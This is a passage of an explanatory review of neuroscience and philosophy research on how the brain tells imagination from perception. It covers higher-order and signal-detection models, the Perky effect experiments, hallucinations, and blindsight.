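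Gershman also thinks the discriminator can explain why people experience some things they believe are there but not others. Someone looking at a patterned bathroom wall seems to see the pattern clearly even at the edge of vision, where the eyes pick up little detail. The same person may be certain that the wallpaper continues behind them, yet has no experience of seeing it there. So how real something seems does not depend simply on how strongly a person believes in it. According to Gershman, people experience the content that the discriminator has classified as real. The brain can simulate the edge of the visual field well enough for the discriminator to classify it as real, but it can't do this for the space behind the head.

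Gershman supports the division of labour with evidence from delusions. Patients with Capgras syndrome believe that an impostor has replaced someone close to them. One explanation is that they recognise the face but lack the usual bodily response to a familiar person. Some patients with damage low in the prefrontal cortex also lack this response but don't have the delusion. He takes this to mean that a delusion requires both abnormal content and a faulty evaluation of it, which in his model correspond to faults in the generator and the discriminator. However, the two groups have damage to different parts of the brain, so they may differ in other ways too.

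Gershman calls the psychological part of his paper "rampantly speculative", and nobody knows how real neurons could carry out this training. The analogy also creates a problem for reality monitoring, because engineers usually want the generator to fool the discriminator, which they can discard after training. A brain whose generator succeeded could not tell its simulations from the world, at least by their sensory content. To tell them apart, it would need either a generator that never fully succeeds, as the relative faintness of most imagery suggests, or a discriminator that also receives cues the generator cannot fake, such as a record of the person's intention to imagine something. Standard generative adversarial networks supply no such record, so a brain that relied on one would be using a different design.

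### Where the models disagree

| Model | What the monitor estimates | What makes a content conscious |
|---|---|---|
| PRM, as Michel presents it | Whether a signal reliably reflects the world now | The monitor sends the belief system a pointer to the signal |
| HOSS (Fleming) | How probable it is that any content is present | The system infers "present" |
| Adversarial account (Gershman) | Whether a sample is real or simulated | The discriminator classifies the content as real |

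*How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty* (Peters and Azimi Asrari, 2025) compares theories by how many dimensions the higher-order state has. In HOSS it has one, the strength of the signal. PRM adds whether the signal comes from outside or inside. Richard Brown's theory, which holds that a conscious experience is a higher-order representation of a representation, also includes the content itself, perhaps in another format. This comparison makes the theories easier to test against each other. If recordings from the prefrontal cortex reveal whether someone sees a face or a house, even when no task requires this information, that supports Brown's theory over one in which the higher-order state holds only a pointer to the content.

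The comparison also shows a limit of HOSS. Since its top layer represents only presence or absence, a vivid mental image and a faint percept could produce the same state there. The person would need some other information to know that one of them is imaginary. PRM can include that information, but whether it is a higher-order theory depends on a step that Michel covers quickly, from "101 reflects the world as it is right now", which describes a signal, to "I am seeing a red dot", which describes a person. Michel thinks that sending the pointer makes the person aware of seeing the dot. Someone could accept the whole mechanism but reject this step, because they doubt that marking a signal as real amounts to awareness of one's own state.

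### Why red looks the way it does

Even if PRM is right about which states are conscious, it does not explain why seeing red feels different from seeing green. Michel and Lau fill this gap with quality-space theory, which David Rosenthal has developed. According to this theory, red and green look different because a person's perceptual system can tell them apart. Most people would say the reverse, that we can tell them apart because they look different. Red is easy to distinguish from green, less easy to distinguish from yellow, and harder still to distinguish from orange or pink. These relations can be drawn as a map in which each colour is a point, and the easier two colours are to tell apart, the greater the distance between them. On this theory, the look of red is its position on that map.

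Lau thinks that a monitor that uses pointers would come to contain this map automatically. In the visual areas, similar stimuli activate overlapping groups of neurons, so they have similar addresses. Scarlet and crimson would have neighbouring addresses, and blue a distant one. A system that handles the addresses therefore has information about which experiences resemble which. Michel adds that a discriminator tracking the signal-to-noise ratio is in effect tracking sensitivity, which determines how well the person can tell stimuli apart. If two colours produced nearly the same activity, the pointers would lead to the same address and the colours would look the same to that person. This may also explain why people struggle to describe a colour except by comparing it with others, since the monitor has only the colour's address and not a description of it.

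Each theory partly fills a gap in the other. Blindsight suggests that being able to discriminate is not enough for experience, and PRM adds a further condition. Quality-space theory in turn lets the pointers specify what an experience is like. But the combination is still open to an old objection. If one person's colour experiences were a mirror image of another's, both could make exactly the same discriminations, and the map would not capture the difference. Quality-space theorists can answer that the human colour map is asymmetrical, so such an exchange would change some comparisons between colours, but this answer depends on a fact about human colour vision and might not hold for other senses or creatures.

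Phillips and Brown object that the areas that process smell are not laid out in the orderly way that visual areas are, so similar smells need not have neighbouring addresses. Lau replies that what matters is how neurons connect, because scrambling their positions while keeping their connections would not change what the circuit computes. Phillips and Brown doubt that this is enough. Thoughts and emotions are even harder to fit into the theory, because it is unclear what it would mean to monitor whether the thought of a theorem reflects the present world. This difficulty goes away if all experience is ultimately perceptual, but Lau does not claim to have shown that it is.

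### One winner, a sample or an average

All of these models explain how the monitor reaches an estimate more fully than how it uses that estimate. Peters and Azimi Asrari treat the decision policy, the rule for turning an estimate into an outcome, as a separate part of any complete account. In 2026 Peters asked which policy a reality monitor would follow when several interpretations compete.

Suppose the evidence on the foggy street gives a 60% probability that a person is two metres to the left and a 40% probability that the person is one metre to the right. A winner-take-all monitor would tag the person on the left as real and ignore the other possibility. A sampling monitor would alternate, tagging the person on the left as real about 60% of the time, much as people shown a different picture in each eye see the two pictures alternately. An averaging monitor would put the person 0.8 metres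 to the left, a position that matches neither interpretation.

Winner-take-all is right on 60% of such occasions, and sampling on only 52% (0.6² + 0.4²). But winner-take-all is best only if all mistakes are equally bad. When it is wrong here, it is off by three metres, whereas the average is never off by more than 1.8. Peters points out that animals' mistakes are rarely equally bad. Tagging a slightly wrong interpretation as real may do less harm than hesitating, while in other situations a false positive could be catastrophic. A brain with uncertain evidence might do better to keep more than one interpretation available. This has some precedent, because people seem to sample or average when they judge whether a sight and a sound share a source.

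It may be impossible to tell from what experience is like which policy the monitor uses. If the monitor also assumes that the world is stable, a winner, a series of samples and an average could all be experienced as a single, slowly changing percept. Learning may be more informative, because winner-take-all systems learn quickly but can be rigid, and they tend to interpret new evidence as confirming what they have already settled on. Systems that keep several options open revise their beliefs more smoothly but learn more slowly. Experimenters could therefore present ambiguous evidence, then reverse it, and measure how quickly people change their minds.

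## Do people mistake imagination for perception, and what decides?

A monitor that infers where a signal came from will sometimes be wrong, and which mistakes it makes depends on how it decides. The best-known attempt to produce such mistakes dates from 1910. *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination* (Dijkstra and Fleming, 2023) describes how the psychologist Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to picture objects at a certain spot on a wall, without telling them that a hidden lantern was projecting faint pictures of the same objects there. All the participants took the pictures for their own imagination. Perky's paper includes the remark "if I hadn't known I was imagining, I would have thought it real".

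Later attempts to repeat this Perky effect had mixed results. Gershman cites signal detection tests by Segal and Fusella in which imagery made people worse at detecting real stimuli, especially when both involved the same sense, and work by Farah and Smith in which imagery helped. The effect seems to need a faint picture, since people recognise a brighter one as real. Many of the later experiments also gave each person a long series of trials, and someone who has caught one real picture will start looking for others. People who know what an experimenter is testing also tend to change their answers to suit, as the neuroscientist Thomas Naselaris points out in Quanta Magazine's *Is It Real or Imagined?* (2023).

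### One surprise per person

Dijkstra and Fleming therefore gave each participant only one chance to make the mistake. They recruited 400 people online and asked them to imagine stripes, tilted left or right, as vividly as they could while watching flickering noise. After each trial, participants rated the vividness of their image from 1 to 5. On the tenth and last trial, real stripes gradually appeared in the noise until people could just about detect them, either at the same tilt as the imagined stripes or at right angles to them. After the usual rating, participants were asked for the first time whether there had been stripes on the screen or only noise, in which case any stripes they saw were imaginary.

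The researchers compared three models of how people might answer. In all three, a person says "real" when the evidence exceeds a reality threshold, set at 2.5 in the simulations. Suppose that, on average, the stripes on the screen contribute 2 to the evidence and the imagined stripes contribute 1.

| Model | Evidence for real stripes, matching imagery | Evidence for real stripes, mismatched imagery | Vividness of matching images when people say "real" |
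|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing and imagining stay separate | 2 | 2 | No different |
| Imagery cancels matching input | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 | Lower |
| The two signals add up | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 | Higher |

The second model would produce Perky's result, because the brain discounts any input that matches what it intends to imagine. In the third model, the brain adds the real and imagined signals and cannot separate them afterwards. The evidence exceeds the threshold on average only in this model, though noise will push it over on some trials in any of them. The third model also makes the odd prediction that people who say "real" should think their own image was more vivid, because real stripes contribute to the same sum as imagined ones.

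The answers fitted the third model. Among the 272 people in the final sample, 41% of those with matching imagery said the stripes were real, against 25% of those with mismatched imagery. In the matching group, people who said "real" rated their image at 3.1 on average, and those who said "imagined" rated it at 2.2. The surprise may have led some of them to rate the stripes on the screen instead of their image, so Dijkstra and Fleming ran a second experiment with 339 people and showed no stripes on the last trial. About 12% reported real stripes anyway, and they rated their images at 2.8, compared with 2.3 for the rest.

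Dijkstra and Fleming excluded many people from their first experiment, including 36 who reported the tilt that was not on the screen. For anyone in the mismatched group, that was the tilt they were imagining, so the analysis may have dropped some of the clearest cases of mistaking imagination for reality. Counting them would raise the 25% figure and narrow the gap between the groups, but it would also add to the evidence that people can take a mental image for something real.

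People also probably don't all use the same fixed threshold. If they did, people who generally have vivid images should say "real" more often whatever is on the screen. They did in the experiment without stripes. But when real stripes matched the image, people whose images had been more vivid on the earlier trials were more likely to say they had only imagined the stripes. Dijkstra and Fleming take both results to mean that vivid imagery makes it harder to choose a threshold that separates imagination from perception. Some people with vivid imagery may have learned to set a high threshold.

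A shifting threshold could also explain Perky's result, though her sample was small and the result may have been a fluke. In 1910 hardly anyone would have expected a moving or projected picture on a wall, so people with no other explanation for what they saw had good reason to think they were imagining it. Reports of the Perky effect declined over the following century as screens became common, and the effect eventually reversed.

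Imagining stripes might instead make people report them by working like attention, which strengthens the response to whatever has the expected tilt, rather than by adding to the evidence. Dijkstra and Fleming think this is unlikely, because that kind of attention makes people better at detecting a stimulus, whereas imagery seems to add the same amount of evidence however strong the stimulus is. People who cannot form mental images also do as well as others on a test of this kind of attention.

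### Where the brain adds the signals

If a single quantity determines both how vivid an image is and how visible a stimulus is, activity in the same brain areas should vary with both. Dijkstra and Fleming looked for such areas in existing scans of 35 people, who rated the visibility of briefly flashed pictures and the vividness of imagined ones. Activity in three areas varied with both ratings: the anterior insula, which lies in a deep fold at the side of the brain, and two regions of the frontal lobes. A program trained to tell high ratings from low ones from the scans in one task could also do so in the other, but was right only 52% or 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

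A study that Dijkstra and colleagues published in *Neuron* in 2025 looked for a brain signal that combines perception and imagination. According to Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality*, people in a scanner watched a screen of static in which faint diagonal stripes appeared half of the time. They imagined stripes leaning one way and reported whether the screen really showed any. They said yes more often when they were imagining the stripes they were looking for, even if there was only static. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a visual area near the temples, predicted whether they took the stripes to be real, including when the stripes were imaginary. The researchers call this activity a "reality signal" and think that it combines input from the eyes and the imagination, and that the anterior insula compares it with a threshold.

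In *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence*, a commentary on the study, Nakamura and Lau (2025) describe the fusiform signals as something that higher brain regions monitor. That reading fits PRM, but the results do not require a monitor that identifies where a signal came from. Comparing one number with a threshold is enough to explain them, which is closer to HOSS. The insula may also be active because the person is deciding what to answer. A better test would be to stimulate the fusiform gyrus and ask people whether things seem more or less real. Dijkstra told Scientific American that her group plans to do this, but that it is technically very difficult. She also expects signal strength to be only part of the explanation, since someone who imagines a pink elephant very vividly will probably still not believe it is real.

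### Knowing that one is imagining

People might confuse the two signals but still sense that their answers are unreliable. Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024), in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, tested this with 102 people, who knew this time that some trials would contain real stripes. In some blocks of trials they imagined the stripes they were trying to detect, in others stripes at right angles to these, and in others nothing. After each answer they rated their confidence with a slider. A second experiment repeated the procedure with 111 people.

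Imagining the target made people more likely to say yes, but no better at detecting it. In the second experiment, their criterion, measured from the midpoint between the noise and signal curves, fell from 0.35 to 0.23, while d' stayed at about 1.7. For an observer with these average values, false alarms would rise from 11% to 13% and hits from 70% to 74%. Imagery added about an eighth of a standard deviation to the evidence in this experiment and about a fifth in the first, compared with a whole standard deviation in the foggy street example. So the confusion is real but small, at least for striped patterns that people imagine on request.

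Someone who knew that imagining stripes made them say yes too readily should be less confident when they say yes and more confident when they say no. The participants showed no sign of this. The amount of evidence they needed before they felt confident shifted along with their criterion for saying yes. In the second experiment, they were slightly more confident in their yes answers while imagining the target. In the first experiment, the raw ratings showed no reliable difference in either direction, so the case rests mainly on the statistical model the researchers fitted to those ratings.

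When asked afterwards, participants in the second experiment correctly reported that matching imagery had made them say yes more often, rating its influence at 68 on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 meant no effect. However, the people who reported the largest influence were not the ones whose criterion had moved most. Participants may have been inferring what imagery should do rather than noticing its effect on them.

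These results count somewhat against the idea that intending to imagine something marks the image as one's own. Participants knew throughout which stripes they were imagining, because the instructions told them, but neither their answers nor their confidence took this into account.

### Hallucinations

On the threshold model, a hallucination could arise because an internal signal is too strong or because the threshold is too low. The first explanation fits a finding reported in the 2022 review by Dijkstra, Kok and Fleming, that people with Parkinson's or Alzheimer's disease are more likely to have visual hallucinations if their imagery is vivid. A 2016 study described in Scientific American fits either explanation. Healthy people listened for sentences hidden in noise while silently saying the same words to themselves, and those prone to hallucinations were more likely to report a voice,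 whether or not there was one.

Expectation seems to matter too. Albert Powers, Christoph Mathys and Philip Corlett (2017) repeatedly showed people a visual pattern together with a faint tone, until some reported the tone when the pattern appeared alone. People who hear voices in daily life did this more often than others, whether or not they had a psychiatric diagnosis. According to the 2022 review, they were also less likely to engage the anterior medial prefrontal cortex, which Gershman suggests is the brain's discriminator. Beliefs can have a similar effect over a lifetime. One comparison of cultures found that people report visions of gods and spirits more often if they think such visions have religious significance and that the world can enter the mind.

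Katharina Schmack and colleagues (2021) studied mice that listened for a tone in noise and showed how confident they were by how long they would wait for a reward. The researchers counted a confident report of an absent tone as a hallucination-like percept. Human volunteers who did a similar task made more of these errors if they were prone to hallucinations, and mice made more when the researchers raised dopamine in part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. Experiments on mice allow interventions that would be impossible in people. But a mouse can wait confidently for a reward without having experienced a tone, so calling these errors percepts assumes an experience that the experiment did not measure.

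If a faulty monitor contributes to hallucinations, the part of the brain that does the monitoring should differ in people who hallucinate. Many researchers have looked at the paracingulate sulcus, a fold in the medial prefrontal cortex that is prominent in about half of people. Simons and colleagues report that healthy people who lack it in both halves of the brain are less accurate at remembering whether they saw something or imagined it. Garrison, Fernyhough and colleagues (2015), in *Paracingulate sulcus morphology is associated with hallucinations in the human brain*, measured it in 113 patients with schizophrenia, of whom 79 had hallucinated and 34 never had. The fold was on average 19 millimetres shorter in the patients who had hallucinated, and each centimetre less on the left side was associated with about 20% higher odds of hallucinating. Classifying patients by the fold's length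 was correct for 70.8% of them, but guessing that every patient had hallucinated would have been correct for 69.9%. The difference between the groups is some evidence about mechanism, but it is of little use for predicting which patients hallucinate.

*Evidence in cortical folding patterns for prenatal predispositions to hallucinations in schizophrenia* found the same difference on the left side in separate samples from the UK and Shanghai. *Reassessing Asymmetry Reduction in Psychosis*, a study of 351 patients with schizophrenia or bipolar disorders, had more mixed results. The fold is normally longer on the left than on the right, and this gap was smaller in patients who had heard voices. But when the researchers sorted the folds into five classes by appearance, they found no significant difference between the two sides.

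The length of the fold also doesn't explain hallucinations in people who are otherwise well. *Paracingulate Sulcus Morphology and Hallucinations in Clinical and Nonclinical Groups* (Garrison, Fernyhough and colleagues, 2018) compared 50 patients who hear voices, 50 people who hear voices at least once a week but have no diagnosis, and 50 people who have never hallucinated. Compared with the people who had never hallucinated, the patients had a fold about 30 millimetres shorter, but the undiagnosed voice-hearers showed no reliable difference. Garrison and her co-authors suggest that overactive sensory areas can produce signals strong enough to get past a healthy monitor, and that patients also have an impaired monitor. They call this speculative, though it matches the two routes that the threshold model allows. The fold forms before birth and hallucinations come and go, so its length can at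 most make them more likely.

### What the prefrontal cortex contributes

Most imaging studies of reality monitoring have tested memory, because it is difficult to test how people tell imagination from perception in real time. Lavallé, Brunelin and colleagues (2023), in *The neural signature of reality‐monitoring*, pooled nine such studies of 172 healthy people in total. They found an effect in the anterior medial prefrontal cortex only at a lenient statistical threshold that did not correct for the number of brain locations tested. Only a difference in the connections of the anterior thalamus survived correction. An analysis of nine small studies can easily miss a real effect, and this one excluded all studies that examined only a preselected area, which supply much of the positive evidence. The paper also cites experiments in which stimulating the medial prefrontal cortex improved people's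 reality monitoring.

Even if the area is important for memories, it did not track vividness and visibility in Dijkstra and Fleming's scans. The brain may therefore use different mechanisms to judge where a memory came from and whether a present experience is real.

In monkeys, activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex differs between a stimulus the animal sees and one it is holding in memory, so neurons there carry some information about the source of a signal. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea cite evidence that the codes for seen and remembered items partly overlap and partly differ, which is roughly what a monitor would need to recognise the content and still tell the sources apart. Researchers can read this difference from the neurons, but that does not show that the monkey's brain uses it, let alone that it determines what the monkey experiences.

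Brain damage could show what the prefrontal cortex is necessary for. Simons and colleagues report that frontal lesions typically cause severe difficulty in recalling where a memory came from, even in people who can still recognise the items themselves, so the frontal lobes are necessary for normal judgements of this kind. But people with frontal damage still report seeing the world. If a prefrontal discriminator determined what they consciously saw, losing it should leave them unaware of much of what is in front of them. Defenders of PRM can reasonably answer that lesions rarely destroy the relevant areas on both sides of the brain, and that the remaining tissue may take over. But then preserved vision after a partial lesion is weak evidence for or against PRM. Poor memory for sources doesn't settle the question either, because it doesn't show whether the patient's visual experience has changed.

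### Seeming real and being conscious

Even if people do compare the combined signal with a reality threshold, this may not explain why anything is conscious. In Dijkstra and Fleming's first experiment, people who decided that they had only imagined the stripes still rated their images, on average, above the lowest point of the scale, so many of them presumably had a conscious image that fell short of the threshold. Crossing the threshold made the difference between imagining and seeming to see, and both are conscious. This adds to PRM's existing trouble explaining conscious imagery, because its monitor is supposed to determine what is conscious as well as what seems real.

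Lucid dreams raise a different problem, because how real they seem does not depend on what the dreamer believes. Dijkstra, Kok and Fleming separate how an experience seems from what the person believes about its source:

| | Person believes the source is external | Person believes the source is internal |
|---|---|---|
| Seems external | Ordinary seeing, ordinary dreams | Lucid dreams, hallucinations with insight |
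| Seems internal | Flashes from magnetic stimulation of the brain | Mental images, memories |

People with Charles Bonnet syndrome, who hallucinate because their sight is failing, usually belong in the top right-hand cell. Researchers have mostly traced their hallucinations to spontaneous activity in sensory areas rather than faults in the frontal lobes. The few studies of lucid dreaming suggest that it involves the anterior prefrontal cortex and that ordinary dreaming does not, though both seem more real than waking imagination. Sensory areas may determine how real something seems, while the prefrontal cortex determines whether the person believes it is real. This would count against PRM, which requires the monitor to shape the experience itself. Alternatively, the frontal lobes may do both, through an automatic route that determines how real something seems and a slower, deliberate one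 that determines belief. Researchers could test these interpretations by looking for changes in the supposed automatic route during lucid dreams or hallucinations that people recognize as unreal.

The two-route version develops the reply that other knowledge overrides the inclination to believe a mental image is real, and extends it to lucid dreams. The automatic monitor classifies every conscious image as real, and the slower process then identifies it as imaginary. In a lucid dream, the slower process correctly identifies the dream as imaginary but cannot reverse the automatic classification. The experiments with stripes partly support this, since people sometimes accept an image as real, and knowing what they are imagining doesn't prevent it. But any inclination to believe a faint image is real must be brief, so an experiment that asks for one answer at the end of a trial could not detect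 it.

The reply also changes what the monitor does. If the monitor accepts mental images and dreams as well as perceptions, it separates signals from noise rather than reality from imagination, which is close to what HOSS proposes. The slower process would then separate reality from imagination, and people seem to remain conscious without that process in ordinary dreams.

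## Can a miscalibrated monitor explain blindsight and overconfident peripheral vision?

A monitor that separates signals from noise needs an estimate of how much noise there is. Lau (2007), in *A higher order Bayesian decision theory of consciousness*, argued that the brain has to learn such estimates over time, in effect from statistics on its own activity, and that it can get them wrong. On his account, conscious perception depends on criteria based on these estimates. He was arguing against theories that equate consciousness with more elaborate or powerful processing. If he is right, a person could be equally good at a visual task in two parts of the visual field yet consciously see the stimuli in only one.

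### Blindsight as an outdated estimate

The most studied blindsight patient, known as GY, lost nearly all of the primary visual cortex in his left hemisphere in a traffic accident at the age of eight, which left him blind to everything on his right. Not everyone with such damage has blindsight. *Human blindsight is mediated by an intact geniculo-extrastriate pathway* describes a test in which 17 patients had to say in which of two intervals a target had appeared in their blind field. It classed 12 as having blindsight and found no remaining visual function in the other five. None of the patients could describe the target, though a few sometimes noticed movement.

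Michel, following Lau, explains blindsight as a monitor's failure to adjust to brain damage. The damage greatly reduces activity in the visual system, both when a stimulus is present and when there is only noise. A monitor still calibrated to the old noise level will therefore misclassify real signals as noise. Ko and Lau (2012) simulated this failure in *A detection theoretic explanation of blindsight suggests a link between conscious perception and metacognition*.

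In the foggy street example, the evidence before the injury averages 0 when nothing is there and 2 when something is, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, and the criterion is 1. Suppose the injury reduces the average when something is there to 0.45 and both standard deviations to 0.3.

| | Criterion | Stimuli reported as seen | False alarms | Correct choice of interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
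| Before the injury | 1 | 84% | 16% | 92% |
| After it, with the old criterion | 1 | 3% | Under 0.1% | 86% |
| After it, with a relearned criterion | 0.225 | 77% | 23% | 86% |

The patient needs no criterion to choose between two intervals and can simply pick the one with stronger evidence. The difference in evidence between the intervals has a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.3 × √2, or about 0.42, so the patient chooses correctly 86% of the time. With the old criterion, the patient reports seeing about 3% of the stimuli. Relearning the criterion would put it halfway between the new averages, and the patient would report most stimuli.

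Nobody fitted these numbers to a patient, but GY's results look similar. *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, by Michel and Lau, describes a 2011 experiment in which researchers weakened the stimuli on GY's good side until he discriminated equally well on both sides. He reported awareness on 43% of trials on the good side and 3% on the blind side. *Blindsight and visual awareness*, by Azzopardi and Cowey (1998), found that his criterion for saying yes lay about two standard deviations above the midpoint between the curves. In the example, the old criterion is 2.6 standard deviations above the new midpoint. When GY had to choose between two intervals, he showed almost no bias.

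Ko and Lau also wanted to explain three other features of blindsight. Patients have low confidence in their answers, their confidence hardly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, and they detect stimuli less well than their forced choices would predict. An outdated scale could account for the first two, since nearly every signal is weak on it, so right and wrong answers get the same low rating. A simulation in *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* had a similar result. When the researchers reduced activity in the first layer of a trained neural network to 1% of normal, the network still discriminated well, but its confidence no longer predicted whether it was right.

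A fixed criterion leaves d' at 1.5 however high it is, so explaining poor detection takes a further assumption. If the criterion varied from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 0.3, the measured d' would fall to 0.45/√(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 1.1, while choices between intervals would be as accurate as before. Azzopardi and Cowey suggested that GY's criterion varies like this for stationary stimuli, which he detects less well than his choices predict. For moving stimuli, his detection and his choices agree.

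Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, tested whether this gap appears whenever vision is weak. They trained two macaques to look towards a target for juice, then removed the left primary visual cortex from each. When a target always appeared in one of two places on the affected side, the monkeys looked at the right place on 94% and 92% of trials. That accuracy predicts that they would detect 88% and 85% of targets when some trials had none, but they detected only 51% and 58%. With faint targets on the intact side, they detected 70% and 84%, about as many as their choices predicted. So the gap comes from the lesion and not from faintness alone. The results don't support the idea of a high criterion, however, because the monkeys leaned towards "yes" where GY leans towards "no". Yoshida and Isa attribute this difference to the task, in which a monkey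 seeks a reward and a person reports an experience. GY also stopped leaning towards "no" when he was told to guess if he was unsure.

If the brain learns how noisy its own signals are, GY's brain should have adjusted to the damage over the decades, and his blindsight should have faded. Ko and Lau suggest that damage to the visual cortex may also disturb the prefrontal cortex, which would impair the monitor itself and could explain why his blindsight persisted.

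### Poor vision, cautiously reported

In *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021), Phillips accepts that the blindsight patient GY has a high criterion but thinks it affects only what GY reports. On this view, patients consciously see the stimuli, but so poorly and strangely that they don't call it seeing. This explanation needs only one conscious signal and one criterion for answering, both of which researchers already use to explain ordinary vision.

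Some of Phillips's best evidence comes from changing the wording of the question. Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth flashed a bright white patch at many places in GY's visual field. He pressed a button almost only for patches near the centre and midline when told to press if he saw something, but he responded across large parts of the blind area when told to press if he was aware of something. In another experiment, researchers told GY where the targets would appear. He picked the correct interval at least 97% of the time at two of these places, reported awareness on more than 60% of trials there, and said he was "seeing a lot". Another patient, SL, said she was guessing when she could only choose between "seen" and "guessed", but on a four-point scale she described some such trials as weak experiences. On trials where she reported no experience, she did no better than chance.

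GY has compared his experience of movement in his blind field to "a black shadow moving on a black background". He could tell red from blue 92% of the time, but when he kept his eyes shut until the colour was on the screen, he was right only 48% of the time, no better than guessing. Phillips concludes that patients like GY mostly notice that one place differs from its surroundings or has suddenly changed, without seeing colours or shapes. Someone with that experience might well deny having seen a light.

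This also weakens the argument from equal performance on the two sides. Phillips points out that a colour-blind person can recognise a stop light by its position, while someone who cannot perceive shapes can recognise it by its colour. They do equally well with different experiences, so GY's experiences could also differ between the two sides, and he might then use a stricter criterion for the stranger experience.

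Michel and Lau accept that patients sometimes have experiences in the blind field, but object that a vague sense that something is there cannot explain how someone knows which way a line tilts. SL was at chance on four of her five tasks, yet reported awareness on more than half of the trials. Her failure on "no experience" trials is therefore much less informative, because she failed on most of the other trials too. GY's reports of awareness also change with a stimulus's contrast, speed or position within the blind field without a matching change in his performance. Healthy people are not very good at keeping different criteria for different places, so it is odd that a patient would do so.

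These replies are strong objections to the claim that conscious experience accounts for everything blindsight patients can do, but weaker ones to the claim that GY usually experiences something, which his answers to Stoerig and Barth make hard to dismiss.

Phillips also has some support from studies of healthy people. Experimenters can mask a picture to make it hard to see and ask people about their confidence in a way that does not depend on how cautious they are. In such studies, Megan Peters and Lau found no sign that people could discriminate pictures they were unaware of. *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception* defends unconscious perception but acknowledges that these studies count against it. Arguments that perception can occur without awareness therefore rely more on blindsight.

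### Seeing more than the evidence supports

If a monitor can overestimate noise, it can also underestimate it, which should make the person too ready to see things. Michel thinks this happens at the edge of the visual field, which is noisier than the centre. Suppose the noise there has a standard deviation of 1.5 and an experimenter strengthens the stimulus to an average of 3, so that d' is 2, as in the centre. With a criterion of 1, which suits central vision, the person detects 91% of stimuli and has false alarms on 25% of trials without a stimulus, compared with 84% and 16% in the centre.

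Researchers call this pattern subjective inflation. In 2011 Dobromir Rahnev and colleagues reported that attention makes people more conservative in judging what they see, and so comparatively liberal about things they are not attending to. Musen Li, Lau and Brian Odegaard later studied detection in the unattended periphery during simulated driving, and in 2018 Odegaard and colleagues compared inflation with the idea that the brain fills in missing detail. According to Michel, these studies found more false alarms and too much confidence for stimuli away from the centre of vision. The monitor may underestimate the noise there, or it may misjudge the shape of the noise distribution, for example by treating extreme values as rarer than they are.

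Inflation could explain why people feel that they see a whole scene clearly. Phillips and Brown point out that Lau's discussion allows two interpretations. Peripheral experience may be poor, and people may wrongly judge it to be rich. Or the monitor may accept weak signals as genuine, so the experience is rich but often inaccurate. Only the second interpretation makes the monitor responsible for the experience itself.

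Noise can also be added directly, as Rahnev and colleagues did in 2012 by using magnetic stimulation to disturb the visual cortex while people made a visual discrimination. People became less accurate and more confident. To see how, imagine a person judging whether stripes tilt left or right from evidence that averages −1 for left and 1 for right, with a standard deviation of 1. The person answers "right" when the evidence is positive and feels confident when it is more than 1.5 away from zero. They are correct 84% of the time and confident 31% of the time. If the stimulation raises the standard deviation to 1.5, they are correct only 75% of the time but confident 42% of the time, because extreme values are now more common and the person still treats them as a sign of a strong stimulus.

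The excitability of the visual cortex also varies naturally from moment to moment, and researchers can estimate it from brain rhythms just before a stimulus appears. When it is high, people more often report stimuli that aren't there. In discrimination tasks, they rate stimuli as more visible and are more confident, though no more accurate. Suppose high excitability adds 0.5 to all the evidence on the foggy street. If the criterion stays at 1, hits rise from 84% to 93% and false alarms from 16% to 31%, while d' remains 2. Michel describes the extra false alarms as conscious hallucinations that result from a monitor that treats excitability as constant.

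*Deflating inflation* objects that Ko and Lau assume, without argument, that criteria and confidence ratings show what a person's visual experience is like. If a person judges confidence only after having the experience, that judgement could depend on outdated assumptions while the experience stays the same. Confidence and visibility differed in experiments described in *Modelling visibility judgments using models of decision confidence*, where most observers became confident in their answers at stimulus strengths too low for them to report seeing anything. Brown and colleagues note that many higher-order theorists rely more on what people say about their awareness than on their confidence. By that standard, the visibility ratings from the excitability studies are better evidence than the confidence ratings under magnetic stimulation.

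Even the visibility ratings could come from a simpler system without a learned estimate. If people consciously see whatever activity exceeds a fixed strength, they will see more stimuli when their neurons are more excitable and fewer when their visual cortex is damaged. Lau's account, unlike this one, predicts that an intact monitor would learn about the extra noise if researchers could sustain it for long enough. The person's overconfidence should then disappear while their accuracy remains low.

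### A criterion for seeing or for answering

Michel and Lau reply to the charge of response bias by proposing two criteria. The perceptual criterion determines whether a signal becomes an experience, and the response criterion determines what the person says. Paying someone to say "no" should change only the response criterion. To support the idea of a perceptual criterion, they point out that neurons that respond to elephants sometimes fire when no elephant is present, yet people don't have faint experiences of elephants all day.

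Phillips is sceptical of the perceptual criterion because it reminds him of the fixed sensory thresholds that signal detection theory replaced. Yes and no answers cannot show which criterion has moved, because both affect the hit and false-alarm rates in the same way. Other results are more informative:

- **Instructions and rewards.** GY reported more when asked what he was aware of, and his caution disappeared when he was told to guess. Neither change should affect what he sees, so at least part of his high criterion concerns what he reports.
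- **Illusions.** When two beeps accompany a single flash, people often see two flashes. In signal detection terms this is a change in criterion, yet it survives training with feedback, so people are probably not just choosing a different answer.
- **Confidence.** Shifts in how things look usually change people's confidence, while shifts produced by rewards need not. Inflation raises both false alarms and confidence, as a perceptual shift should. GY is an awkward case for Michel and Lau here, because he was as willing to bet on his answers on the blind side.
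- **Direct control of neurons.** Miaomiao Jin and Lindsey Glickfeld used light to control neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice and could make the animals more or less inclined to respond, with little effect on sensitivity. They changed the neurons unpredictably from one presentation to the next, too fast for the mice to have adjusted a decision rule.

The mouse experiment shows that not every change in the measured criterion is a response bias. Whether it supports a separate perceptual criterion is less clear, because stronger activity would also push more signals past an unchanged response criterion. Phillips could say that the mice had stronger conscious signals. To distinguish his view from Lau's, researchers would need two conditions in which a person detects and discriminates stimuli equally well, uses the same response criterion, and still reports different experiences. Michel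 and Lau admit that the experiment with GY did not meet these conditions, because it matched only his discrimination.

### Strong signals that disappear

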